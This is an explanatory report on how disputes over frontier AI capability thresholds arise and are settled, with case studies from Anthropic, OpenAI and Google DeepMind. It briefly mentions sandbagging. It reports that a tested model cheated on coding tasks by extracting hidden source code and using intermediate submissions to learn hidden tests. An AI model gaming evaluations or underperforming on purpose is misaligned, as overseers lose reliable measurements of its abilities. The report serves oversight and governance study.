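# How to settle disputes over whether a frontier AI model has crossed a safety threshold that cannot be defined precisely

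## What is a capability threshold, and what follows when a model crosses it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. In late 2026, the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini are frontier models. These models learn from very broad material, so one that can coach a student through organic chemistry may also be able to coach someone through making a nerve agent. Its developer often learns the extent of that ability only by testing the trained model. Capability thresholds, a response to this problem, are stated levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or its developer should hold it back.

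Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also set out what the company will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. They have since served as a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

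### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

A framework starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do what harm with a model's help. In one scenario behind Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a person or small group with ordinary scientific training makes and releases a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic sets the threshold at the amount of help that would make this a serious danger. Its staff then test whether a model can supply that help. Someone with authority decides whether the model has crossed the threshold (the determination), and safeguards follow from that decision.

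Testers can't let novices try to build a real weapon, so they use substitutes such as questions about laboratory practice, harmless tasks that resemble steps in the dangerous one, and trials with human volunteers. The trials aim to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the other resources open to them. In a simple version, one group works with the model and another with a search engine, and the gap between their results is the uplift. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. The same model would probably show less uplift if it were compared with what anyone can download in 2026.

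Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed when testers let it reason step by step, give it tools, or keep the best of many attempts. Poor elicitation therefore makes a model look safer than it is. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported on its updates page that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. The original policy had set numerical requirements, including 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety margin between the model under test and the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort real adversaries would make, because the science of testing could not yet support a precise margin. A model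 might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and OpenAI lists this among the risks for which it is still developing tests.

Companies mostly make the determination themselves. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only where Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review determinations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Google DeepMind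 involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". An outside analysis of its current policy, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic must commission a full external review when a risk report covers a model over its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether the model is over that threshold, so the requirement depends partly on the company's own judgment. The Trust can request a review in other cases, which reduces that dependence somewhat.

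### What the thresholds say

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, sets the weapons threshold at models able to "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but it gives no similar example for "significantly", the word that a determination depends on. If a model spares a novice a month of reading, whether that help is significant depends on how much of the difficulty lay in the reading and how much in the laboratory work. Two competent biologists could disagree about that after seeing the same test results.

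The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses two capability levels. In announcing it, OpenAI said a model reaches High if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical if it "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". "Unprecedented" is hard to apply. Criminals and states already break into computer networks, so someone has to judge when a faster and cheaper way of doing it counts as a new pathway. The framework also has more specific levels for each field. For cybersecurity, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems independently, or to carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. That is more concrete, but someone still has to decide what counts as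 "well-protected" and "little". OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so this wording may change.

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of frontier models, and the company looks for the levels of ability at which such risks would call for additional mitigations. A reader has to decide how many deaths or how much economic damage counts as "severe", and how likely the harm must be. In April 2026 the company added a second kind of level in certain fields, the Tracked Capability Level.

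The developers already know this. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Capability, risk, outcomes and compute

People who disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold sometimes mean different kinds of threshold. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do regardless of safeguards, while a risk threshold concerns the harm to expect once safeguards are in place. A model that could teach weapon-making, but has filters that almost nobody can get past, may be over a capability threshold and under a risk threshold. In practice, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed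 an early warning threshold. Google DeepMind's process also allows for both questions, since it involves analysing a model's capabilities and then making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

An outcome threshold concerns what happens in the world, or what someone expects to happen. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes both a capability test and an outcome test, and meeting either is enough. The capability test is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The outcome test is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, in which the rate of progress doubles and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power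 and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not count by itself, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

A company can meet an outcome threshold without any single model having crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a report dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that its newest released model had not crossed it. Anthropic also specified in July that the threshold would remain uncrossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress held steady.

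Anthropic has another threshold that depends on use as well as ability. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. A company could bring a model over this threshold just by giving it more permissions, without changing the model itself.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate that amount before training begins. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California uses 10^26. Compute is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on another proxy, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do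 Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Pachocki did not say where the first limit should lie.

### What hangs on the answer

Determining that a model has crossed a threshold most directly changes how the developer guards the model and who may use it. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter for automated research. They would require a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state, or the developer's own chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches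 its High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical.

Delay is a more burdensome consequence. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model Astra. OpenAI had made no final determination, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked broader safeguards across training to the possible crossing and a separate security breach. By then, the Free Press Journal reported, the company had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. In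 November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Crossing a threshold does not always lead to a pause. Anthropic's original policy committed it to stop if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Since February 2026 the company has promised delay only in narrower circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead over competitors or when those competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It says it remains free to pause in other cases. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a trial 14-day period in which it will not use a new frontier-advancing model to improve later ones. OpenAI's leaders called the same day for safeguards before AI systems cross successive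 thresholds of intelligence.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so how a company interprets its own wording can become a legal question. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to connect its practices to the Californian act and to the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic also handles statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents, so a finding under its voluntary policy does not necessarily settle its position under a statute. Anthropic included its November determination in a prospectus, the document that a company gives to prospective investors, so shareholders now also have an interest in whether a model has crossed a threshold.

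People who look at the same evidence have reasons to want different answers about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that declares a crossing may lose months, and OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively. A developer that wrongly denies one may face lawsuits or worse. A rival gains if a competitor has to stop, but under the same interpretation of the threshold it may have to stop too. Officials who worry about cyberattacks have reason to welcome an early finding, while those who want their country's companies to stay ahead may not. In the United States, where both views are present, do Rosario reports that President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development just as an incoming Democratic Congress may press for rules. Critics of the companies tend to suspect that loose wording favours whoever applies it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,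 a critique from 2025, concluded that the framework was not "much of a commitment".

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and suggests that third parties should eventually judge developers' safety arguments. There are three main ways to settle a dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold. A fixed definition sets the threshold in advance as a measurable quantity, so that applying it takes little judgement. An expert panel is a group of specialists who examine the evidence and give a verdict. A dispute procedure is an agreed series of steps (notice, evidence, a hearing, a decision and an appeal) that ends the disagreement without first settling the definition.

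## Why can the threshold not be defined precisely?

People who disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold may be disagreeing about facts, words or values. The two biologists discussed earlier see the same test results and disagree about whether a model significantly helps a novice make a weapon. If one expects novices to succeed with the model's help and the other expects them to fail, they disagree about a fact. If both think the model would save a novice about a month, but only one calls that significant, they disagree about what the word means. If they agree on how much the model helps and how likely an attack becomes, but not on whether the benefits of releasing it justify the risk, they disagree about values. Further testing can settle a factual dispute, but not what a word should mean or how much risk to accept.

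### How to tell the disputes apart

*Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a test for whether people are arguing about a word. One of its examples is William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man has gone round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

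Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and ask the parties to state their disagreement without it. If they can, at least part of the dispute is about something other than the word's meaning, and they can argue about that directly. If they can't, the dispute is probably verbal. If their new sentence contains another doubtful word, they ban that too and try again. Chalmers allows an exception for very basic words. In a language whose only moral word was "good", for instance, people who gave it up might be unable to state a real moral disagreement.

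The biologists can try this with "significantly". If one says a fifth of novices would succeed with the model and the other says a twentieth, they still disagree, and an experiment could show who is closer. If both say a tenth and find nothing else to argue about, their dispute was verbal. But they might both say a tenth and still disagree about whether anyone should release such a model. Chalmers's test shows that this dispute is about more than a word, but to tell whether it is about facts or values, they also need to ask what evidence would change either person's mind. If they accept all the same predictions and still want different decisions, they differ in values.

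Chalmers points out that the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. Many disputes are also partly verbal. Whether a threshold poses a factual or a verbal problem therefore depends on what the people in each dispute disagree about.

A dispute over a threshold can matter even if it is only about the meaning of a word. Chalmers notes that the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has broken a law or fulfilled a contract. Safety frameworks resemble contracts in this respect. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model gives "significant" help, someone has to decide what counts as significant, even if everyone agrees about what the model can do.

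### Why "significantly" has no exact boundary

The sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle, shows why that decision is hard. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, but if you repeat this often enough, you seem forced to call a single grain a heap. The same argument applies to uplift. A model that cuts a novice's preparation from two years to two weeks clearly gives significant help, and so does one that saves an hour less. After enough such steps, the argument implies that a model that saves no time also gives significant help. That is absurd, yet nobody can name the hour at which the help stops being significant.

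The words that define such a threshold are vague. They have borderline cases, where it is unclear whether they apply even when people know all the facts. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think vague words have exact boundaries that we can't discover. Such boundaries would be little help to a developer. Chalmers observes that two people who accepted this theory and agreed on someone's height could still have a verbal dispute over whether he was tall.

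A developer could choose an exact boundary, such as 500 hours saved. It would then have to treat a model that saves 499 hours differently from one that saves 500, as the law does with drivers on either side of a speed limit. Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. But even with an exact number, the developer would have to apply it to situations it didn't foresee.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this problem open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule may never have thought about toy cars, and so never decided whether the peace of the park mattered more than the children's fun. Hart argued that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't settled what they want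 in the cases they didn't foresee, so someone has to decide when such a case arises.

AI developers face the same two limits, and the models they assess change quickly. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in 2023. Helping a novice then meant answering questions. Models can now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions, so a model might do much of the work itself. OpenAI anticipated one such case in 2025 by assigning its Critical level to any model that could, when connected to the right equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. A model that could complete most of the process but needs a person at two points is harder to classify.

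Anthropic has already had to revise its threshold for automated research for similar reasons. It published a new version of its policy in February 2026, then clarified the definition in April after readers pointed out unclear wording. In July it clarified another case, involving slowdowns. Each change answered one question, and more will probably arise.

Developers also have a reason to keep some definitions private, since a precise list of dangerous kinds of help could be useful to an attacker. In a comparison of developers' frameworks from 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, noted that Anthropic shared its list of specific weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations, and that Meta withheld details of how someone might carry out its threat scenarios. Outsiders may therefore be arguing about looser wording than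 the company's own testers use.

### A laboratory trial that supports two answers

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

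The researchers had decided in advance to judge the result mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

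Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 85%.

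One careful reader could conclude that these models were below the threshold. The main comparison showed no benefit, and the more favourable estimate came from an analysis devised afterwards. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial also did not require participants to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

Another careful reader could conclude that the models had crossed it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and a person with more time might turn that lead into success. Anthropic's earlier wording assumed an attacker with up to a year, while the trial lasted eight weeks. The trial was also too small to rule out a considerable effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of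 detecting a doubling of the odds.

Even without the word "significantly", these readers could disagree about what novices would achieve in a year. A longer and larger trial could help with that. But suppose it confirmed the researchers' estimate that AI made success on the core tasks about 1.3 times as likely. Starting from 6.6%, about nine novices in a hundred would finish instead of seven. The readers could accept this figure and still disagree about whether two more successes in a hundred make the help significant.

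They might also find that they had been arguing about values. One may think an extra two capable people in every hundred is far too many when a single attack could kill thousands. The other may reply that hardly any novices would attempt an attack, and that the same model helps many more people develop medicines. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This clarifies the size of the harm, but the readers still have to decide how small its probability should be.

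The word "significant" can also mislead because it has a different meaning in statistics. When Hong and colleagues report no significant difference in the main result, they mean that chance could plausibly explain the difference they saw. In the threshold, the word refers to how much the help matters. A small trial can miss an effect that matters a lot, and a very large trial can detect one too small to matter.

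The trial tested models from mid-2025, and the paper warns against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Later models may well give more help. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic model card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the company's threshold for known weapons. Part of the evidence was that the model could save even experts substantial time, which is a reason for concern but only indirect evidence about whether a novice would succeed.

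### One model and three measurements

Even when a test needs no human volunteers, the result can depend on how the testers score it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

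GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that METR would use to check its work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was about 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours and several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

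Here the disputed word is "success". Everyone can agree about what the model did in each attempt, but someone who wants to know whether it can do honest research will count a stolen answer as a failure, while someone worried about hacking may see the theft as evidence of a dangerous skill. If they describe the results without using the word, much of the disagreement disappears. They still don't know whether the model could have solved the tasks without cheating, but more testing could help answer that, particularly as METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

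METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's framework defines that threshold as a superhuman AI research scientist, or progress about five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. METR based its judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

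An imprecise measurement was tolerable here because METR had other reasons to think the model was well below the threshold. If OpenAI had set the threshold at a time horizon of 50 hours, whether the model had crossed it would have depended on the method of counting. The model would have been under the threshold at 11.3 hours and over it at 71 or 270.

### Could experts agree on sharper wording?

Some test designers think developers could prevent most such disputes. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds that are easy to measure, correspond closely to the danger, and are clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has exceeded them. It also recommends that experts argue about the definition while the test is being designed, before there are any results. This is sensible, because it is easier to agree on a definition when nobody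 yet knows whose model it will delay.

Gekker and colleagues take their examples from cybersecurity, where the approach looks promising. One possible threshold is whether a model can write malicious code and move between machines inside a network with a high probability of evading standard security software. Testers can choose the software, set a number for "high probability" and test the model on a practice network they build, but they cannot test a threshold for biological weapons this directly.

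For biological risk, developers have agreed on the general danger but not on how much help from a model should count as crossing the threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, described an emerging consensus around models that significantly enable people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. It also collected the wording that six companies were using in May 2025.

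| Company | How much help | Who receives it | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" | a non-expert | other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" | people with a basic science or technical background | online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" | an actor with few resources | not stated |
| Meta | "sufficient" capabilities to succeed | small groups with low or moderate skill | currently available resources |
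| Microsoft (Critical level) | "significantly lowers the barriers" | a low-skilled actor | not stated |
| OpenAI (High level) | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | a novice with a basic relevant background | tools available in 2021 |

Some of this wording prevents disputes. Two people applying OpenAI's threshold, for example, don't have to argue about whether to compare a model with the tools of 2021 or today's. But none of the companies says how much help is enough to cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers had to use their judgement, and suggested that they try to agree on what "significant" means. Nine months later, Hong and colleagues still found no consensus on what counts as meaningful help for a novice.

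Experts could agree on a number, for example that a model crosses the threshold if it doubles the share of novices who complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. That would settle most of the dispute about what the threshold means, but people could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it. The trial's 95% interval for those tasks ran from 0.69 to 2.35 times the original success rate, so the models could have been on either side of the threshold. A larger trial would narrow the range, but it would take time. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of this trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

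Passing a written test might reveal little about how dangerous a model is, even though such a test would be much quicker and experts could easily agree on whether the model had passed. Leading models were already outperforming experts on some biology tests, yet access to them did not measurably increase the number of novices who completed the core tasks. xAI's 2025 framework used a different kind of numerical limit, requiring its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute found that this limit was not tied to any particular threat scenario. The limit also measures how often a model refuses to help, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

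Rewording a threshold can also change which models it covers. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons originally concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic changed this to whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout a weapon's development, and described the change as a clarification. The new version gives testers a clearer standard, because they can compare a model's work with a specialist's. But a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing its best specialists might have met the old description but not the new one. People who worry most about such teams could reasonably object that Anthropic had raised the threshold.

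## How have disputes about particular models been settled so far?

In four of the five best-documented disputes, the developer decided whether its model had crossed a threshold. In the fifth, the US Commerce Department acted against two of Anthropic's models, and the dispute ended in negotiation.

### How a developer makes a determination

OpenAI described its process in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. In September 2026, while it was rewriting the framework, it still judged its newest model by the April 2025 thresholds.

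Before release, OpenAI runs each new frontier model through a set of automated tests. For each test, it chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders. It also considers how reliable the tests are and what other evidence it has, so a high score alone does not decide the matter. If every score is low, the group can stop there, so a danger that the tests miss may never lead to a dispute.

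The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee may review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but outside experts take part only if OpenAI invites them. In November 2026, OpenAI used looser wording, saying that the group "may" review determinations. This could mean less scrutiny than the framework describes, or just that the company now makes many smaller determinations during training.

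Anthropic's chief executive likewise makes the final decision, together with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company gives a regulator or an independent tester a vote.

Other developers say less about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper found that the frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer's. These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with careful but undocumented habits would score badly. But outsiders who want to challenge a determination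 have little other evidence to use.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects to this arrangement, noting that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of whether their own products are safe. It calls for governments, academics and civil society groups to help set AI thresholds as well as check them. Companies can reply that they know their models best and can act within days. The cases give some support to both sides.

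### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it also switched on stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including filters to block help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for any model over its weapons threshold, whose wording already included "significantly help". Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that its newest model had crossed this threshold, although it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It did not say that Opus 4 had crossed it.

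Part of the evidence on Opus 4 came from a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, the developer's report of its test results, people with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that scores five times as high would mean significant additional risk, and that scores up to 2.8 times as high would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below 2.8, but so close to it that Anthropic did not think the trial could settle the question.

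Anthropic applied the safeguards at once instead of testing for longer before deciding, and called the step precautionary and provisional. It explained that testing takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that using the safeguards early would let it learn how well they worked. It might relax them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. This was an early use of a rule-out standard, under which a developer treats a model as over the threshold unless the evidence shows that it is below.

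The precaution was a fairly small burden on the developer because the filters targeted a narrow range of dangerous requests and most customers could use the model much as before. A developer that had to stop training whenever it was unsure would bear a much larger burden and have a stronger reason to find that its model was below the threshold.

Anthropic had avoided a dispute about the model's abilities, but outsiders still disputed what its precautions implied and whether its safeguards were strong enough. Newman and colleagues saw such precautions as "an implicit admission that the risks are real", whereas Anthropic presented them as a response to uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before the release. The standard no longer required protection against some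 sophisticated insiders. Greenblatt welcomed the safeguards but thought a company should not lower a requirement just before it has to meet it.

Google handled a similar uncertainty differently that spring. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks but had not reached the capability threshold, according to Newman and colleagues. Google thought a revised model might reach the threshold within months, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. An early warning level gives a developer time to prepare, though people can also disagree about whether a model has reached that level.

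### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the opinions of their users

Anthropic's threshold for automated research at the time was the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. This is more concrete than "significantly help", because Anthropic employs such people and knows what they do. But the job includes choosing which experiments to run and noticing when a result looks wrong, and automated tests measure those skills poorly.

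When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it relied partly on a survey of 18 staff who used Claude heavily for programming to judge whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. None of them thought the model could completely take over a junior researcher's job, but half said it had at least doubled their productivity. Both answers can be true, because a tool can greatly speed up a researcher's programming without being able to do the rest of the job.

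By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the system card said that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, meaning that it scored so highly that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. The determination now rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. All 16 said that Opus 4.6, even with better tools and software around it, could not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

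A unanimous answer from 16 people is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random from a large group of similar staff, about one in six of that group could have disagreed and the survey might still have included none of them. A larger survey would reduce this problem, but not the risk that colleagues share blind spots. The 16 also worked for Anthropic, which had a financial interest in the answer. Their productivity estimates varied so widely that they may have been using the model for very different work, or guessing.

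One advantage of the surveys over the automated tests was that people who use a model every day see it lose track of a project or defend a bad idea, which a test made of short tasks can miss. The judgement of sixteen such people may well be better evidence of whether the model could replace a junior colleague than another test that it passes easily. Anthropic could have made that judgement easier to check by asking each person to name tasks the model could not do, and then testing it on those tasks.

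In addition to relying on the survey, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Its policy would have required this report if the model had crossed the threshold. As with Opus 4, the company took a precaution without concluding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

Later in February, Anthropic conceded that its assessments had become too subjective and replaced this threshold with one that concerns all of its researchers or the overall pace of AI progress. The new threshold gives the company more to measure and is harder to reach, since a model could replace every entry-level researcher long before it could replace the senior ones.

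### GPT-5.3-Codex and three words in a table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first model the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, a precaution taken without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which seemed to describe a finding rather than a precaution. OpenAI applied its safeguards against misuse by customers either way.

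The dispute was about a different set of safeguards, those against misalignment. An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for a model with High cyber capability. Five days after the release, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

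OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed these safeguards only if it had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that came with the model.

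The ambiguity comes from a table in the framework. The words "in conjunction with" a long-range autonomy capability appear in the column that describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability, but not in the next column, which lists the safeguards. A second table, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any of the main categories, again with no condition about whether the model is autonomous. The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading.

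OpenAI's reading partly fits the purpose of the text. If a model can only do this kind of harm when it can act alone for a long time, a model without that ability may not need the safeguards. Under the framework, a lack of autonomy can count as one argument that a model is safe from misalignment, but OpenAI is supposed to make that argument in a safeguards report and support it with tests. On the company's reading in February, a model that lacked autonomy did not need the misalignment safeguards at all, so OpenAI could rely on that lack of autonomy without proving it in the report.

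The Midas Project's case had a gap too. The table requires the misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside OpenAI, but the complaint was about the model's release. To show a breach of that requirement, the group would also have needed to know how OpenAI's staff were using the model.

This dispute was mainly about the meaning of words, so further tests of GPT-5.3-Codex could not have resolved it. A court or regulator could have, but the law gave them little guidance. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

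OpenAI released the model under its own reading of the rule and explained that reading in the safety report it published at the same time. A clarification months earlier, before anyone knew which model it would affect, would have been more convincing. The company may well have intended this meaning all along, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether it adopted the reading because it was convenient.

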